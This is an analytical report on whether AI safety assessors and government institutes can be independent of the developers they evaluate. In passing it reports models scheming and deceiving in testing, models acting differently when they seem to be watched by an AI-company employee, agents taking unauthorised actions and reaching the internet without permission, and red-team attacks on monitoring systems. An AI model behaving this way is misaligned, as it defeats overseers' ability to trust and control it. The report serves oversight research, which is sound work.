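Mortgage-backed securities, which pass on the payments from large bundles of home loans, tested the independence of rating agencies more than ordinary bonds did. A company that issued a bond every few years was a minor client, but a few investment banks put together most of the mortgage securities, and each could take a great deal of business elsewhere. Many highly rated mortgage securities collapsed in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Frontier AI, with half a dozen large developers, looks more like the market for mortgage securities than the market for corporate bonds.

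Legal penalties for inflated mortgage ratings came late, with S&P and Moody's settling with the US government in 2015 and 2017. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) cites these settlements in discussing the complaint that neither damage to their reputations nor regulatory penalties deter the agencies enough. An analyst who approved a bad rating in 2006 could have changed jobs several times before the firm paid. The threat of a lawsuit should deter assessors more when harm appears quickly and victims can trace it to them. Few AI catastrophes would meet both conditions, and the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from most of the resulting lawsuits.

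### What carries over to AI

These studies suggest that AI developers will get somewhat kinder findings from assessors they choose and pay, but they don't show how much kinder. The 80% drop in false reports in Gujarat came from a market where auditors often skipped the work, and nobody has shown that AI assessors do that. The 8% difference in labour audits may be a better guide to how a professional firm behaves under modest pressure. Gujarat's factories cleaned up because they feared the pollution board, so honest AI assessments may change little if nobody can penalise a developer that gets a bad one.

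AI safety certification is unlikely to get an experiment as good as Gujarat's, because there are too few developers. Suppose six developers each have two assessments a year, half of the assessments go to randomly assigned assessors, and someone can later establish whether each pass was correct. Even if random assignment cut false passes from 29% to 6%, as large an effect as in Gujarat, researchers would need about 84 assessments, which would take seven years, to have a good chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect as small as the one in labour audits would take far longer.

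The biggest difference between pollution testing and AI safety certification is that certifiers can't always establish the correct answer. A second team with the same equipment can measure a chimney's soot emissions again ten days later. Some questions about AI can be rechecked in much the same way, but the most important ones can't.

| What the assessor reports | How someone could recheck it | How much the recheck would prove |
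|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the tests its policy promised | Read the same records | A lot, if the records are complete |
| The model gives usable help on 2% of dangerous chemistry questions | Repeat the test on the same version of the model | A lot, if the developer has kept that version available |
| Attackers can't get past the safeguards | Have another team attack them | A successful attack disproves the report, but a failed one proves little |
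| The remaining risk of a catastrophe is acceptable | Ask another expert | Little, because honest experts may disagree |

Rechecks are therefore most useful for catching skipped or badly run tests. That alone makes them worth having, since the evidence from Gujarat suggests they may improve even client-paid work. But a developer and its assessor could agree to be strict about the items in the first two rows and generous about the last, where nobody can prove them wrong.

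Gujarat's accuracy bonuses would be risky to copy for the same reason. Paying auditors to match the colleges' readings worked because the colleges were measuring actual pollution. If two AI assessors have to guess how likely a model is to deceive its developer, a bonus for agreeing would reward each for guessing what the other will write, and an assessor that spotted an unusual danger would lose money by reporting it.

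Regulators could partly solve this problem by testing assessors on cases where the answer is already known. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and then checks whether the inspector reports it. Undercover vehicle tests use a similar idea. Officials in Salt Lake City tried them in 2001 and found that nearly 10% of stations were openly testing one car in place of another. A government laboratory could train a model to have a hidden fault, such as giving dangerous answers after a secret phrase, and ask several assessors to examine it as if it were an ordinary product. The laboratory could then compare the assessors who found the fault with those who didn't.

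If assessors could tell the planted models from real ones, they would work harder on the planted ones. To prevent this, the laboratory would need developers' help to imitate their systems. The laboratory would also be limited to planting the kinds of fault its own staff know how to make, so an assessor might find every one and still miss a danger nobody has thought of.

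## How AI assessors are funded and whether it shows in their findings

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI assessors. The available evidence consists of their funding disclosures and a few cases in which outsiders can compare a published finding with the pressures on the people who made it. Most of these cases involve METR, which takes no money from AI companies but can't do its work without their cooperation.

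### Four assessors compared

| | METR | Apollo Research | AVERI | Accenture, for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, plus a small EU contract | Unclear | Donors, including some employees of frontier developers | Anthropic |
| Free use of models | Yes, a significant amount | Unclear | Five developers have offered it | Comes with the job |
| Ties disclosed | Friendships with developers' staff, and a shared building | General conflict-of-interest policy | Donations from developers' current and former staff | Unclear |
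| Developer's power over publication | Has ranged from redaction to a full veto | Unclear | None reported | Redaction, under Anthropic's general pledge |

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors, and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It raised about $71m in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Developers give it free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

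METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier developer.

That rule covers fees and employees, but not investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants come largely from Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This is a much weaker tie than a fee, since METR has many other donors and Anthropic can't tell either man to stop giving.

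The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is mainly a think tank, though it plans some pilot audits. Its co-founder Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI and led *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal for deep-access audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage disclosed donations from former employees of frontier companies and from several current non-executive employees, whose donations METR would refuse. Other donors include AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents, and Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers. No donor supplies a majority of AVERI's funding.

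AVERI rarely judges individual developers, so its funding is more likely to affect the rules it recommends. AIUC and Fathom would gain influence or business if audits became standard, while employees with shares in a developer might prefer lighter audits. These interests conflict, which gives AVERI some protection from all of them.

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes its policies on conflicts and publishing, but it is unclear how much of its income comes from developers. Apollo has made unwelcome findings. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. By then Anthropic was releasing a later version, so the disclosure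 did the company less harm than it would have a few months earlier.

Accenture is the clearest case of an assessor paid by the developer. Anthropic said in October 2026 that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole is too large to depend on Anthropic, but Kalkar and colleagues describe its deal with Anthropic as the start of a full evaluation practice. The partners who run that practice could come to depend on Anthropic as much as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron.

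Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to sell Claude-based services to large organisations and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule out embedded evaluators that do other significant business with the developer, so it would probably exclude Accenture. Anthropic's other named evaluators are METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks.

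### METR's October review of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of July, arguing that there was little risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", but their best guess was that the risk was low.

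These judgements are compatible because METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. On that view, the finding of low risk becomes less reliable as the models improve.

METR based the review on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the work as "relatively lightweight". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could report this conclusion, but readers could not check the examples behind it.

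Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after seeing Anthropic's comments and reported that none of its conclusions changed.

This is evidence that METR can criticise a developer on which it depends for access, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if METR concluded that the risk was high. Anthropic could tolerate a review that criticised its reasoning but accepted its conclusion. A review that rejected the conclusion might have forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, so the company would have had much more reason to use its veto. The reviewers also knew about the veto while writing, and outsiders can't tell whether that led them to leave anything out.

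METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR didn't think the report adequately supported that claim, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR wrote an updated review and published both versions, with an appendix on the differences between them. Other assessors should do the same, so that readers can judge whether the developer improved its evidence or the assessor softened its criticism.

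### More access, less published evidence

In November METR published two more studies of Anthropic, with much better access than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company.

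| | October review of misalignment | November study of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The private report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's power | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

With better access, METR learned more than it had in October, but its readers could check less of its reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a respectable reason from a company that has called for the whole industry to slow down, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead over competitors would give the same reason, and an outsider can't tell which motive is the real one.

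METR negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of the November study at least know where the gaps are, which most published evaluations don't show.

METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August report produced at least one useful correction. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, while still considering it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators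 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate for 1.97, but the public would have had only the more reassuring one if no outsider had read the private version.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, calls this kind of work "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean to imply wrongdoing. An assessor sees private facts and publishes a conclusion that depends on them, but not the facts themselves. Financial auditors do this routinely. Readers accept it because they know roughly what an audit involves and can assume that another accountant would have followed similar rules.

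AI assessors can't yet count on that kind of trust. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If experts don't agree on how to draw conclusions from the evidence, a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether the assessor's reasoning was sound. That is true even if the assessor has no ties to the developer, so independence alone wouldn't make a heavily redacted report convincing. A practical compromise would be to give the full version to a second assessor or a government agency.

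The pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* involved a different compromise. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence about whether their AI agents could escape control. METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

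In return, the companies got some anonymity. Shlegeris notes that METR deliberately made it very hard to compare them. That probably helped persuade four competitors to take part. Policymakers still got a picture of the industry, but a bank choosing between Google and OpenAI would have learned little about how they differed.

### Friendships and effective altruism

METR's personal ties drew criticism in September 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems.

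Curi's main example came from the investigation into an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

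On those dates, the investigation would probably have met the rule for American financial auditors, which bars people from auditing a company if their spouse sits on its board. A later METR review of OpenAI would break that rule if the same person worked on it. METR could avoid this by keeping that person off OpenAI work.

Critics of METR's ties raise two concerns that would bias its findings in opposite directions. Friends at Anthropic might make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass the company, while a conviction that AI could destroy humanity might make the same evaluator too quick to see danger. These biases may not cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger from AI in general and still be too trusting of a company whose staff share those worries.

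SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, is concerned that METR may be too lenient with Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks similar rules would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

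METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that evaluators without such ties are hard to find in so small a field. Developers could hire large consultancies, whose staff are less likely to share a building or a circle of friends with them. But a consultancy may have commercial ties instead, as Accenture's case shows, which create a much clearer incentive.

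METR's confidentiality policy, which sorts sensitive information into six levels of secrecy, also limits what outsiders can learn about its funding, its relationships with developers and its access to unreleased models. METR has obvious reasons to keep some negotiations private, but the terms on which a developer grants access are as relevant to independence as a fee would be. METR should publish those terms for every assessment, as it did for those in October and November.

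### Evaluators with a badge and a desk

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI made a similar promise the same month.

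METR's team started work at Anthropic in October. Its six members have company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, a clear improvement on the terms METR had agreed to earlier for the October review.

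Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. But AI assessors are less independent than bank supervisors, whom a bank can't dismiss. Gyges objects that METR has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it, and too few staff. Both points are correct, but Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. METR's reviews had already exposed weak evidence, and one led Anthropic to revise a report.

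Anthropic could make evaluators' access harder to revoke without waiting for a law. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of the company's directors. In August, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could ask for an outside review of the risk report but hadn't done so. If the Trust appointed the evaluators and only it could dismiss them, executives who disliked a finding couldn't end the arrangement by themselves. Audit committees at American companies have a similar role.

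Embedding auditors also creates social pressure. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who get a desk and go to Friday staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

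Chiodo also argues that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are no more useful to them than none. Closeness to staff is therefore hard to avoid, since an evaluator who keeps their distance will miss what only the staff can explain. Rotating auditors is the obvious compromise, because returning auditors recorded fewer violations in the labour inspections.

Models may also behave differently with embedded evaluators. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, which gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company, though the average effect was small. Embedded evaluators whose accounts look like employees' accounts may see slightly better behaviour than the public does, so they should run some of their tests under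 other identities.

The amount of material is another difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had reached the internet without permission. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Six evaluators couldn't read that many, so they would have to rely on Anthropic's search or design their own. A search that uses Claude to look for misbehaviour by Claude needs some independent testing.

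The same episode produced good evidence that outside review helps, because preparing for it led Anthropic to catch its own mistake. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed, which revealed a fourth incident from January. METR hadn't yet found anything itself.

### The dispute over publishing

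Amodei's September proposal gave embedded evaluators the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact anything security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but it couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts out by reserving a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards predicted that redactions would be a political and commercial question.

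By November, Kalkar and colleagues were citing press coverage of tensions over publication as a threat to the new evaluations. METR's November study contains evidence for both sides. Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions, including the one in the companion review that a warning threshold might have been crossed, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for those conclusions.

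Chiodo's position seems too strict. An assessor that insisted on publishing everything would see very little, because no developer would show it the details of an unreleased model's training. Some of those details could help a thief or a careless competitor. But almost everything at a company like Anthropic is proprietary, so an exception for proprietary information would be very broad. A neutral person with access to the full text could decide disputed redactions, so that Anthropic could protect its secrets without having the final say on what counts as one.

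### Limited access and short tests

Most outside assessors get much less access than METR now has at Anthropic. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers restrict evaluators' access to details of their models and to information about the models' effects on society. Developers have also demanded results on extremely short deadlines.

The time assessors are given can matter as much as their access. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. An honest assessor with only a week may therefore report finding nothing, and the developer can accurately quote that report as reassurance.

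Even a few weeks can be enough to find faults. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities. Neither exercise could rule out further vulnerabilities. Both companies allowed METR to announce the results, which is modest evidence that developers will accept bad news about a fault they can fix.

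Assessors have to decide how to treat what a developer won't show them. If they give their best guess, a company with something to hide benefits from hiding it. If they assume the worst, they may be wrong. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a website that graded developers, initially gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed so little. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the site less credible. Assessors can avoid much of this problem by reporting their best guess and the developer's refusal separately, so that readers don't treat missing evidence as evidence of a fault.

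### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known dispute over a developer's payment to a supposedly neutral evaluator concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch updated its paper to disclose that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

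OpenAI had commissioned and owned the problems, and had access to most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about its role. A developer with the answers could train a model on them, and the model could then get a high score without being any better at mathematics. OpenAI had agreed not to do this, but only verbally.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake in not negotiating harder to tell its contributors sooner about its partnership with OpenAI. The agreement had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive, so that it could check whether a model did worse on them than on the rest.

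There is no good evidence that the money led Epoch to favour OpenAI. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. Epoch explained that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, so the gap didn't prove that the original score was false. Still, Epoch published a result that was awkward for the company that had paid for the benchmark. After the row in January, though, Epoch's reputation would have suffered badly if outsiders had caught it protecting OpenAI.

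Keeping the sponsor secret did more damage than the payment. If Epoch had named its sponsor at the launch, mathematicians could have considered that when deciding whether to contribute, and journalists could have asked about access to the answers before repeating the 25% figure. A contract that forbids an assessor from naming its client should itself count as a serious conflict of interest.

Epoch AI is now more open about its funding. Its *Funders* lists its work for OpenAI on the original FrontierMath benchmark and on two further FrontierMath projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the data. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners, and it has committed to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic grant-maker, paid $70,000 for improvements to the benchmark in March 2025 and has given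 Epoch almost $48m in total since 2022.

Epoch publishes the size of most large donations but not of its contracts with companies, so outsiders can't work out what share of its income comes from OpenAI. It may also leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. This policy is reasonable for a research group that wants more money if AI grows quickly, but would be a poor one for an assessor certifying those companies' products.

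### What the published reports leave out

Published critical reports prove that an assessor can criticise, but not how often it does, because the public can't count the reports that developers blocked. Suppose an assessor carries out ten reviews and four are critical. If developers block three of the critical ones, the public sees seven reviews, only one of which is critical. Although the assessor was honest in all ten, its published reviews make the industry look much safer than the full set would.

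An evaluator may choose a less sensitive question or soften a sentence to protect next year's access, and a redaction statement won't reveal those choices. Shlegeris says Redwood is in a better position than most because losing its official relationships with developers would be a nuisance but wouldn't threaten its existence. METR's large pool of donations gives it similar financial security, but much of its most valuable work now depends on access inside the companies.

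The cases also provide very little evidence about whether fees affect findings. METR's criticisms came from an assessor that Anthropic doesn't pay, so they can't show how a paid one would behave. It isn't clear who paid for Apollo's test of Claude Opus 4. Epoch did publish an unwelcome result about a company that had paid it, but that is only one case, and others could have challenged the score. Accenture's work is too recent to judge.

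No published study has compared AI assessors' findings by who paid them. Anthropic could provide a first comparison, because METR, which is funded by donors, and Accenture, a commercial evaluator, are now both working there. If they separately answered the same question about the same model, and each published before seeing the other's answer, outsiders could compare how many faults each reported and how serious each considered them. One comparison would prove little because the teams also differ in skill, but repeating it at several developers with different pairs of assessors would gradually separate the effect of funding from that of skill.

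## Can public bodies be independent and capable enough?

Governments can test AI models at public expense, so the developer has no fee to withhold. But a government laboratory may have too little money to do the work well, or be too close to the politicians who fund it. Britain and the United States each announced a laboratory in the same week of November 2023, and three years later they are in very different condition.

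### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI reports funding of £66m a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1bn of public computing. Its testing team is the largest at any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

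CAISI, the American centre, gets $10m a year, about one-eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that calls the centre "tiny". Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change follows an order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), to use the president's preferred term throughout the executive branch.

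| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66m a year | $10m a year |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Much smaller, with no permanent director since July 2026 |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| How it gets unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Who can change its priorities | Ministers | The Commerce Department and the White House |
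| Recent published tests | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, among others | The Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, among others |

CAISI also has competing duties. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is also "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and is supposed to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Congress once had the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate nuclear power. It split the agency in 1974, largely because critics thought the commission favored promotion over regulation.

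### What the British cyber tests showed

AISI tests how well models can attack computer networks by using "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency.

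AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for Zero Energy, the hardest cyber test. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so a well-guarded company might still keep them out.

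Within eight months AISI had built a test hard enough to separate one generation of models from the next, which is good evidence that a public laboratory can do technically demanding work. AISI now needs a harder test, because one that a model passes 12 times out of 12 can't show how much more the model could do.

The work relied on access that OpenAI was free to refuse. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do. It expects to test other developers' models, but the Zero Energy results so far cover only OpenAI's.

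OpenAI also had little reason to resent the December result, since it had itself already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk. A better sign of independence came in September, when AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target uses.) OpenAI kept working with the institute after this unflattering report.

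### Political control in place of commercial control

Public bodies can face political pressure, much as private assessors can face pressure from developers, who can hire someone else next year if they dislike a report. A president or minister who dislikes a public body's report can replace its director, cut its budget or give it a different subject. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change may have been a sensible use of limited staff, but it was a political decision, and a later minister could narrow the work again.

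CAISI has had a more difficult year. In April 2026 it lost a new director within days of hiring him. His replacement resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of its parent agency, NIST, in temporary charge (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think direct access to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money, and both could be right.

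In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. NIST does list recent guidance under the centre's new name, including a draft on measuring how much AI increases what a person can do, which is open for comment until February 2027. But guidance can't embarrass a particular company, and CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were unlikely to upset an American one. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI didn't need their developers' permission to test them.

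Garcia and Siegel Singh, who proposed a federal clearinghouse for audits, say the Supreme Court has made political control harder to prevent. In their memo for the Federation of American Scientists, they predict that two of the Court's decisions will leave neutral technical oversight by independent agencies "significantly eroded".

Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer defer to agencies on what an unclear law means. Suppose Congress required developers to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level and an agency ruled that one company had failed. The company could challenge the ruling in court, and a judge would decide what "acceptable" means without giving the agency's view any special weight.

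*Slaughter* arose from President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Congress had tried to protect commissioners by letting presidents remove them only for specified causes, such as neglect of duty. If a president can dismiss them at will, a fixed term does little to protect commissioners who report unwelcome findings.

The argument from *Slaughter* is more worrying than the one from *Loper Bright*. *Loper Bright* is about legal interpretation, whereas whether a model broke into a simulated network is a technical finding. Congress can also limit the ruling's effect by defining the terms in a statute or expressly leaving the definition to the agency. But *Slaughter* limits the kind of body Congress could create to replace CAISI. The usual safeguard against political control is to give the person in charge a fixed term, and in the US that no longer looks sufficient.

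Congress could instead put the testers in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office. The president can't dismiss the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. A testing office set up the same way couldn't license or fine developers, because the Constitution leaves enforcement to the executive branch. It could still examine models and publish the results if an executive agency enforced its right of access.

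Britain could more simply protect AISI's independence by law, as it does for the Office for Budget Responsibility, without changing what AISI does. The Treasury funds the Office, but a parliamentary committee can block the appointment or dismissal of its leaders. The Office publishes economic forecasts that governments often dislike.

### A review process the public can't read

Outsiders can't detect political or commercial influence over a process whose rules are secret. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a voluntary system for government review of the most capable models. Under this system, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an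 intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order gave the design work to the Treasury and the departments that house the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency, and required them only to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

Officials finished the framework by early August and kept it confidential. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People familiar with the contents told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework excludes open models and spreads the review among several officials instead of giving it to one office. They also said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry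 didn't know which models the framework covered.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and CDT headed the list, which included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. In their letter, posted by ARI (2026), they accept that some parts may have to stay secret but ask for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They argue that if only the largest companies know the rules, smaller and open-source developers will be at a disadvantage and the reviewers may fall under the large companies' influence. They add that Congress is trying to write its own law on frontier AI without being able to see how the existing review works.

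The letter also warns that the government could deny or restrict the public's access to models. The order's wording rules that out, because it says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval. But an export-control order froze Anthropic's strongest models in the same month, so a developer might reasonably wonder whether the review is voluntary in practice.

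There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, but not for hiding who makes the decision or what happens after a bad result. A law could require the reviewers to publish a summary of every finding, favourable or unfavourable, within about 90 days, and let a court or an inspector general rule on disputed redactions.

### Access, donations and former colleagues

A public laboratory that tests companies' models by invitation has some of the same reasons as a charity to be tactful. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test their models before release, and it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these companies is legally required to continue.

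Governments have more to bargain with than charities. They buy a lot of software, and their staff have classified weapons knowledge that developers need for their own safety work. They can also threaten legislation, and a company that shut AISI out would have to explain its decision to them.

A legal right of access would be better than relying on this leverage. It would have to cover unreleased models and versions without safeguards, because access to the public product would not have been enough for the Zero Energy tests. The European Commission has a legal right of access but only a small evaluation unit. Britain has a larger team but no such right, and CAISI has little money and no legal right of access.

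Developers have good reason to worry about handing over a model with its safeguards off. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI found AI agents doing things it hadn't authorised. It published an incident report, and on 1 October 2026 it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. AISI deserves credit for this openness, but the incident supports giving access only to bodies that meet strict security requirements. A law that compels developers to share models should also set those requirements.

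**Companies do fund a project that AISI runs.** The Alignment Project gives research grants for work on making AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing business were among its backers when it began in July 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI promised £5.6m of the total, which had by then reached £27m.

OpenAI provides about 21% of the grant programme's money, which would break the 10% or 15% limits that some professions place on fees from one client. However, the money goes to outside researchers and doesn't pay for AISI's tests of OpenAI's models. AISI also has £66m a year of its own, so it could keep running without OpenAI's contribution. The greater risk is that officials come to value the companies as partners and hesitate to criticise them. AISI could avoid this risk by taking industry money only through a compulsory charge, or by giving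 the grant programme to a separate research council.

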